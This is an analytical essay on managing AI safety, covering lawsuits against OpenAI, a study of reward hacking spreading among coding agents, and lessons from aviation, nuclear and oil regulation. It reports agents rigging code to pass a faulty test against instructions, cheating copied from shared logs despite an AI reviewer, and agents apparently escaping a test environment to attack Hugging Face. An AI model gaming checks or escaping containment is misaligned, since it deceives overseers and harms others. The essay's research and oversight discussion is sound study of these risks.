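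Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026 and now uses software to predict which accounts belong to minors. Some of the states' evidence may predate these changes. The states answer that added safeguards do not show that the chatbot is now safe enough. Outlook India notes that the child-safety group Common Sense Media has also questioned whether the new protections work as intended.

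Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI's statements to reporters mostly list product features. They don't include the figures that would show whether detection leads to help: how many conversations its staff review, how long a flagged one waits, and how often reviewers and specialists disagree.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, so detection seems to have worked and the failure came later.

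British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. The province alleges that the reviewers who read the conversations judged the threat credible and recommended telling the authorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI's leaders declined because the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The company closed the account, and the user opened another.

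OpenAI disputes that it had evidence of an imminent attack, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. The company has also said it would have reported the account under rules it adopted after June 2025, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. So OpenAI chose its own threshold for reporting accounts and has since changed it.

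If the province is right, the reviewers had the skill to recognise the danger but could act only on the user's account. Closing it was the nearest thing to a stop, and may have made matters worse because the company then had to find the user again under another name. The province also claims that one telephone call could have prevented the shootings, which is much harder to establish because nobody knows what the police would have found eight months earlier.

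### Reading private conversations

Lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Whatever the company's motive, even a very good detector could flag thousands of harmless people. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that a detector flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of everybody else. It would flag about 8,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged user in 90 would be dangerous. The inputs to this example are invented, except for the 800 million, which was roughly ChatGPT's weekly total in late 2025.

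At 20 minutes each, reading those cases would occupy about 75 full-time reviewers, which a large company can afford. Deciding what to do next is harder. If the reviewers cleared nine in ten of the harmless people and reported all the dangerous ones, the police would still receive nearly 900 reports a week, about 800 of them concerning novelists, angry teenagers and others who meant no harm. A visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

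Suicide risk is far more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each person would take about 2,800 full-time reviewers. No company seems likely to have staff read all of these conversations, so software has to respond to most of them by offering a crisis line or passing the conversation to a more cautious model.

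Besides the expense, having people read these conversations could discourage users from seeking help. People tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor, partly because they believe nobody is listening. If they expect a stranger to read their words or call the police, some of those most in need may stop talking. Florida's complaint against OpenAI shows how hard it is to protect both privacy and safety, since a company cannot detect a child's distress without examining what the child writes. The complaint faults OpenAI for collecting sensitive information about users' health and families, and also for not warning parents about what their children discuss.

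The argument for letting reviewers read an AI's conversations is that they may be able to prevent harm to people who never agreed to take part. Therapists' duty of confidentiality is similarly limited. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, that a therapist who knows a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person, even if that means breaking confidentiality. But a therapist has clinical training and usually knows the patient, whereas a reviewer may have only a transcript and ten minutes to read it.

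A company can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy and still detect problems. Software can screen conversations first and pass only the flagged ones to a reviewer, who sees the text without the user's name. Only an escalation handler can unlock the user's identity, and doing so leaves a record for auditors. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying general patterns in which a model summarises and groups conversations so that analysts see the groups and not the individual chats.

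These measures suit sudden dangers better than slow ones. A reader can recognize a single threat in a short anonymous extract, but Brooks's delusion was visible only in the whole history, which reveals far more about a person. For slow harms, it is probably better to change how the chatbot behaves, for example by having it disagree more in long conversations, than to have staff read months of someone's private thoughts. But when a user threatens another person, the argument for a human reader who can call the police is strong.

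OpenAI's critics also cannot check its judgement, because they cannot see the killer's conversations. The company gave them to the police after the shooting but has refused to show them to the provincial government, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. An independent assessor with confidential access could examine such decisions without publishing anybody's chats.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

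California sued OpenAI on November 16 over agents that act on other computers. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's claim that hundreds of agents took part over more than two days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that they had escaped their test environment. OpenAI says that it has published a technical report and an independent one, warned the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI lab has faced the same challenge.

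Watching hundreds of agents one at a time could miss what they do together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with 17 experiments on about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade rigging code to pass and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly.

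In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. So a company that tested this model's agents only individually and then deployed them in teams would have badly underestimated the risk of cheating.

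In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record where other agents could see it, and 34% of them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gives agents a working method for cheating and a kind of permission. A reviewer can therefore judge each agent's output correctly and still leave the team worse behaved than before.

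The timing of a warning made a large difference. When an honest agent posted a message about the faulty test and the cheat carried no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, so correcting the record late helps but does not replace getting it right first.

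Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share after three rounds was 12%.

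Some results are more reassuring. On a second problem, none of the roughly 3,000 agents in the networks cheated. Agents carried the habit of cheating into a new task in the same conversation, but it mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Restarting agents between jobs may therefore be a simple precaution. The choice of model mattered even more, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model.

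The experiments have limits. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody has shown the same effect among customer-service agents, but if they consult a shared log of past cases, one improper refund marked "approved" could become a precedent for other agents.

A manager of such a team would need to check the shared log as well as samples of each agent's work. Before launch, the manager should also test the agents together with a planted bad example to see how far it spreads. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes checks that the agents cannot see. Deleting rejected work from the log also seems sensible, but Vaid did not test it.

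### What governments ask for

Singapore's government published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises companies to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as payments and other steps that are hard to reverse. To guard against automation bias, it also recommends training overseers to recognise common failures and regularly checking whether their oversight still works.

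Anthropic's shop met the first of these recommendations, since a person approved each purchase. Approving purchases would not have been enough for the onion contract, because the agents were ready to agree to it in a chat message before any money moved, so a company also has to count promises as actions.

The framework also calls for companies to link each agent's digital identity to a person, department or supervising agent, so that they can find the owner more easily when something goes wrong. It recommends testing agents together as well as separately, which is consistent with Vaid's results. It also lists having agents monitor other agents as an option. Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat this way but did not contain the spread of cheating, and the Seymour Cash case shows that this kind of monitoring can fail altogether when both agents have the same weaknesses.

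California takes a narrower approach, with a binding law on companion chatbots that came into force in January 2026. It does not cover bots that only provide customer service. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and must publish the details. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made, though this number will not show whether users got help. The law does not require a person to look at any conversation, so a company could comply with an automatic message and no reviewers.

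The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act do not usually cover an ordinary chatbot or shopkeeping agent, but they cover AI used in hiring. According to Fortune, the lead agent at Andon Labs' café screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and offered a barista a job without a person making any of these decisions. When the Act's hiring rules begin to apply in December 2027, a Stockholm café that recruits this way will need someone with the training and authority to overrule the agent's choice.

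## How does this differ from managing safety in aviation, nuclear power and oil?

Companies that run robotaxis and chatbots mostly decide for themselves who is fit to oversee these systems. Airlines, nuclear power stations and oil platforms have less freedom because, after decades of accidents, their regulators set rules for the people in charge as well as for the machines.

### Who may be in charge

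The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British airlines, requires each one to appoint an accountable manager. Under the CAA's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, this manager must have the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for everything the rules require, and is responsible for running an effective management system. American airlines have an accountable executive, who has the final say over operations, controls the money and staff, and retains ultimate responsibility for safety, according to LegalFix's *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel*. Someone who controls the budget cannot blame an understaffed night shift on another person's spending decisions, as a head of safety could.

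An accountable manager needs authority more than expertise. For the upkeep of aircraft, the CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* requires the manager to show only "a basic understanding" of the regulation. The manager must appoint other people to run safety and compliance, and they must have direct access to the manager. The CAA looks for technical knowledge one level down, and expects the heads of flight operations, crew training and ground operations to have practical experience of aviation safety standards. This arrangement works only if the accountable manager listens. Cruise's chief executive also controlled the money and the fleet, but turned down the request to ground the cars.

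Nuclear rules cover far more people. In Britain, only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" may do work that could affect nuclear safety, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). That includes maintenance fitters as well as shift managers. People who control or supervise the operations that matter most to safety also need a formal appointment. The company decides who meets these requirements, and ONR inspects how it decides.

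The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and licenses each reactor operator itself. Candidates take a written exam and a practical test that includes a simulator. A licence lasts six years, and its holder must pass an operating test every year and work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to stay on active duty. Remote agents have no comparable system to keep them in practice with a tool for rare emergencies.

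British nuclear companies also have to justify their staffing as a whole. According to ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline*, they keep a "nuclear baseline" showing that their structure, staff numbers and skills are and remain suitable, and they assess any reorganisation against it. A rule like this would have made Uber examine what its second operator contributed before it removed the job.

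Managing an offshore oil installation is a severe test of judgement. During the Piper Alpha disaster, the manager never ordered an evacuation, and the industry began to worry about its choice of managers. *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment* reports interviews at 38 oil and gas companies in Britain. The companies wanted calm, decisive people who could take command, but mostly chose them on past performance and recommendations, without formal tests.

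Assessors now watch candidates deal with simulated emergencies. Oil & Gas UK's *Industry Guidelines for the Management of Competence and Training in Emergency Response* (2010) recommends that the team include a qualified assessor and someone who knows the installation and its hazards, but not a line manager who needs the candidate for the next trip. The team builds the scenarios from the installation's safety case. Some require a set response, while others develop in ways that no plan covers. Candidates explain their decisions before the team reaches a verdict. The team does not have to tick off every criterion, and it finally judges whether the candidate would make the right decisions in a real emergency.

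Testing continues after appointment. Installation managers take part in an exercise at least once a year, and at least every three years a trained, independent observer watches them handle one whose content they don't know in advance. A robotaxi company could test its incident commanders in the same way, with a scenario such as a car that has stopped on top of somebody while the mobile network is failing.

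Personality tests are a less promising shortcut. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, funded a small study comparing installation managers' personalities with their performance in a simulated emergency. The researchers considered the findings preliminary.

### What good safety managers do

Rules of this kind specify who is responsible for safety, but not what makes someone good at that job. In 2008 Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, proposed the idea of "safety intelligence" to help top managers understand safety rather than just say they value it. The industry had reason to care because investigators had linked a 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people, to the way senior managers had dealt with safety.

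*Safety Intelligence*, by Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues, describes two studies of what safety intelligence involves. In the first, 76 safety directors and managers from European air traffic organisations, most of whom met their own chief executive daily, described the ideal chief executive. Social competence accounted for 16% of their answers, safety knowledge for 15%, and personality and leadership style for 14% each. Much of what they said about social competence concerned listening.

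The second study consisted of interviews with nine senior managers at three national organisations, averaging about 75 minutes each. Social competence and safety knowledge again came first, this time by a wide margin, making up 33% and 29% of the coded material. The two studies differed on motivation. Safety managers wanted a chief executive who was careful to avoid bad outcomes, but the senior managers mostly described themselves as eager to get things done. Fruhen and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads may explain the difference.

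These studies record opinions about good managers, and neither compared managers with their organisations' accident records. Safety directors may also value a boss who listens partly because they want to be heard themselves. In a later study, the same team interviewed 60 senior managers in Europe and North America. Those who considered more issues and sources of information when working through a problem also described more behaviour that showed commitment to safety, though this evidence also rests on what managers say.

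Research on front-line staff has gone further. Psychologists use the term "non-technical skills" for abilities such as keeping track of a situation, making decisions, communicating, leading and coping with stress. Airlines began to teach them around 1980, after crashes in which the aircraft worked but crew members failed to share what they knew. Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations of this training and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Airline crashes are so rare that it is hard to tell whether the training prevents them.

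Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 108 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 74 of which had trained their surgical teams to brief one another and challenge mistakes. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in a year at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others. Hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training, so other differences may explain part of the gap. This is still stronger evidence than exists for any personality trait, and it favours teaching people to speak up and listen over searching for a certain type of person.

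Remote assistance centres need the same skills, because an agent who sees blood on a camera has to tell someone who can act on it. But a manager with all these skills may still not know how to assess a new version of an AI model.

### Six differences

The most detailed assessment from inside one of the older industries is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR to work out how the nuclear industry could use AI safely. Its arguments are relevant to several of the differences in the table.

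| Point | Airline, reactor or oil platform | Robotaxi fleet or AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Slow, with review of each important modification | Frequent software or model releases |
| Failure modes | Engineers can list most of them from the design | Nobody can write a complete list |
| Experience | Decades of shared accident records | A few years, split among software versions |
| Operator | Usually in the cockpit or on the site | Often in another city, or not watching at all |
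| Consent | Passengers and staff chose to be there, but neighbours did not | Pedestrians and other drivers did not choose |
| Supplier | A maker with legal duties for an approved product | Often a general model whose training data the customer cannot inspect |

Aircraft designs change slowly. A maker needs approval for a significant design change, and an airline may fly the same type for 30 years. Adelard says that engineers can usually show that a repair to conventional software adds no new faults. But retraining a machine-learning model to fix a fault can change its behaviour on any input, including inputs unrelated to the fault. Even reordering the training data can produce a noticeably different model.

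Adelard therefore expects a company to repeat the full validation after almost any change to the model, and to decide before development whether it can afford this for the system's whole life. Taken literally, this would rule out the frequent releases that robotaxi companies make. Their managers need to know how to judge an update, including which old evidence still applies and what result would make the company withdraw the update.

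A model can also drift, losing accuracy without any update, for example because a sensor slowly degrades. Adelard notes that narrowly focused training data can make a model more accurate at first but more vulnerable to drift. A manager used to conventional equipment might wrongly assume that the risk stays the same as long as the model does.

Chemical engineers look for hazards by applying guide words such as "more", "less" and "other" to each part of a plant in turn. Less cooling water, for instance, means a hotter vessel, so the team asks what would detect that. The method works well because the team knows how much water there should be.

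Engineers often have no such reference for AI. Adelard points out that if they could write down the right answer for every input, they could probably program the system conventionally, without AI. Without a complete list of right answers, they cannot list every wrong one. Testing the extremes is not enough, because a model can fail on an ordinary input between two that it handled correctly. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that learns to recognise the hospital's name on an X-ray instead of the disease, because most of the positive cases came from one hospital.

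Managers must therefore plan for failures that are not on the list by asking what the system could do at worst and what would prevent it. In a nuclear plant, a valve that physically cannot open past a certain point limits the harm from any instruction the AI sends. A spending cap does the same for a shop agent. Adelard warns that tight limits remove much of the benefit of using AI, so somebody has to decide how much freedom is worth the risk.

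**Experience.** The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. Driverless taxis have carried the public in the United States only since 2020. With less operating history, managers of autonomous AI have to rely more on test results, which are easy to misread.

Suppose a detector looks for leaks in photographs of a plant. It spots 95% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1% of pictures without leaks. Because leaks are rare, its developer tests it on a set in which half the pictures show one.

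| | Developer's test | Working plant |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Pictures that show a leak | 1,000 | 100 |
| Leaks found | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 10 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 9% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the plant 10 out of 11 alarms are false because what it looks for is rare there. A manager who sees only the 99% would have no reason to expect this. A chatbot company's search for violent users would flag mostly harmless people for the same reason. Adelard also warns that companies often split one collection of data into a training part and a test part, so both lack the same situations. It found little evidence that the confidence scores some models produce match their chance of being right.

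People in aviation have begun to treat this as a skill for senior managers. According to Aerossurance's *Safety Intelligence & Safety Wisdom*, Kirwan and Nigel Makins, also of EUROCONTROL, distinguish an organisation's quantitative information about threats from "safety wisdom", the judgement senior people use to decide how to respond. A robotaxi executive needs both, and will often have to decide before the data are conclusive.

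Pilots fly with their passengers and offshore managers live on the platform, so both share the danger they manage, unlike people who oversee autonomous AI remotely. Oil & Gas UK recommends that managers new to an installation spend time there with an experienced colleague, so that they know its layout before they have to direct people in an emergency. By contrast, a remote agent in Michigan may never have visited the Texas junction on the screen.

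Air traffic controllers direct aircraft from the ground, but the pilot is in the aircraft and can report what the controller cannot see. When a driverless car stops, its remote staff may depend on a police officer or a passer-by. Their manager has to treat the data link as safety equipment and know what the staff can do if it fails. They also have to work well with people outside the company. Oil & Gas UK recommends an exercise with bodies such as the coastguard and the police at least every three years, and robotaxi companies could do the same with the fire service in each city.

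Workers on an oil platform consented to the job, receive training and elect safety representatives. British risk guidance tolerates more risk for workers than for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) suggests an upper limit of a one in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and one in 10,000 for those members of the public. Adelard expects decision-makers to go on using this guidance for AI.

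A pedestrian beside a robotaxi belongs in the second group, although ordinary traffic already imposes a similar risk. Road crashes kill about one American in 8,600 each year, which is above the British limit for the public, but most of the dead were travelling in vehicles. A manager who promises to be "safer than human drivers" is therefore setting a lenient standard. The promise also covers only an average, so a fleet could reduce deaths overall and still increase the danger to children near school buses. Managers need to discuss the remaining risk with the people who bear it, who have no contract with the company and no union to represent them there.

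A chatbot user chose to use the product, but perhaps only by accepting terms that few people read. That choice is hardly consent to gradually losing touch with reality, since nobody knowingly agrees to that.

Waymo develops its own driving software, but many companies depend on a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic for the model behind their agents. Adelard notes that such models often come without a clear record of their code or training data, so they may contain hidden faults, including deliberate ones that appear only in particular circumstances. It still thinks a general model can be a reasonable choice for low-hazard work, where building one from scratch would cost more than the reduction in risk is worth.

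Airlines have also suffered from what a supplier did not tell them. Boeing's manuals for 737 MAX pilots left out a system that could push the plane's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In the nuclear industry, a company should guard against this by being an "intelligent customer", with enough knowledge of its own to specify a supplier's work, check it and refuse it.

For a company that buys an AI model, this means asking the supplier how much notice it gives before changing or withdrawing a model, whether customers can stay on a fixed version, and what failures other customers have reported. It also means keeping private test cases to check new versions without relying on the supplier's scores. A manager who cannot get answers can at least limit what the model can do.

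### How much carries over

The argument that AI safety can be managed much as it is in these industries starts with hazard analysis, which Adelard emphasises. Adelard's main advice is to analyse the whole system, including the people, data, suppliers and other software around the model, because nobody can gain enough confidence in the model alone. It thinks the guide-word method could extend to problems specific to AI, such as plausible false answers and misplaced trust.

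Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents in complex systems often happen without any component failing, because the parts interact in uncontrolled ways. She proposes asking which unsafe actions the controls should prevent and why they might fail to. This approach predates today's AI and does not require a complete list of faults. Older industries' lists were incomplete too. The Fukushima nuclear plant was prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

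Reporting culture carries over too. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and controllers, who get some protection from penalties in return. Adelard wants operators to challenge an AI system whenever something seems wrong, even if an investigation finds no fault. The need for clear authority also carries over. Much of what went wrong at Uber and Cruise resembled problems already known in North Sea oil in the 1990s.

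Fruhen and colleagues also think their findings would apply in many other industries, and Rudin and colleagues draw on hospitals and mission control for their advice on robotaxi centres.

The argument that AI is different rests more on evidence of safety than on how safety is managed. Adelard concludes that nobody can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. In Britain, the case for a nuclear plant's safety software relies on two kinds of evidence, and both are weaker for AI. The first is proof that the developers followed good practice at every stage, but good practice for AI is new and changes quickly. The second is independent checking, but outsiders can do little with a trained model except test it, and tests cover only a tiny part of what it may encounter.

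In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby describe the traditional approach of trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that can stop it. They note that a simple device can detect that a tank is too hot, but a device that stops a car from hitting a cyclist has to recognise the cyclist, which probably requires AI too. This limits the approach, because the device may then share the faults of the AI it is meant to stop.

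Unlike the equipment in these older industries, AI agents can pick up bad habits from each other, as Vaid's agents did when they copied cheating that had been accepted, and can persuade their operators that everything is fine. A manager from the nuclear industry would bring useful habits to a chatbot company but would have no experience of either problem.

### The nuclear regulator's test

Adelard's work for ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, applies a cautious industry's own standards to AI. It sorts uses by how much freedom the AI has.

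| Level | Nuclear example | Similar use elsewhere | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Finding documents for an operator | Summarising a crash for the incident team | Noticing what the AI left out |
| Advice | Highlighting a person on a security camera | Proposing a route for an agent to approve | People trust it too much, or ignore it after false alarms |
| Limited control | Adjusting the flow through one pipe | Paying refunds up to a cap | Predicting when it will be wrong |
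| Full autonomy | A robot that plans its own work in a closed area | Driving a robotaxi | Nobody can list everything it might do |

Adelard advises the industry to develop methods for the first three levels before attempting full autonomy. For now, it expects full autonomy to be acceptable mainly where every possible action is safe, as with a robot in an enclosed space. A robotaxi on a public street could not meet that condition. For nuclear sites, Adelard thinks the most realistic arrangement is for a person to approve all decisions or the most important ones. It considers AI that keeps learning while in service infeasible to justify in most cases.

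Adelard allows other ways to justify an AI system. A company can show that the system tolerates the AI's failures, that something else catches them in time, or that the AI removes a greater danger than it creates. In the small shop that Anthropic's model ran, many mistakes were tolerable because they cost only money, and a person who approved purchases caught others. A robotaxi company relies heavily on the third argument, because its strongest claim is that its cars crash less than human drivers. Its managers' ability to read statistics therefore matters more to safety than it would in a plant with thick walls and automatic shutdowns.

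ONR has also tried AI with the industry. Regulators and companies worked together for seven months on AI that interprets images and sorts data, and ONR published the results in May 2026 (ONR, 2026). The partners included Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, and Rolls-Royce Submarines, according to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing*. These are modest uses, close to the information and advice levels.

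Adelard's doubt that language models have any real grasp of the subjects they discuss looks too sweeping now that such models do original mathematics. Adelard's main objection still holds, because it concerns what a company can demonstrate to a regulator. A more capable model may be right more often and still have no complete specification. Adelard also says little about harm to users from long conversations, a risk that a nuclear site has no reason to expect.

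Other industries may find the requirement about people the hardest to meet. Adelard says overseers need several kinds of knowledge, including how AI fails, how data can mislead and when a use raises ethical problems. It also says that operators must in a sense be able to do the AI's task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Nuclear engineers can still recalculate a result or inspect a weld. Remote agents can judge a junction only while they keep their own experience of driving, which automation tends to erode. Nobody can read a million conversations to check a chatbot's summary of them.

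Even the nuclear industry has not settled what to require of operators who use AI. Adelard's 11 topics for further research include defining the competences and mindset these operators need.
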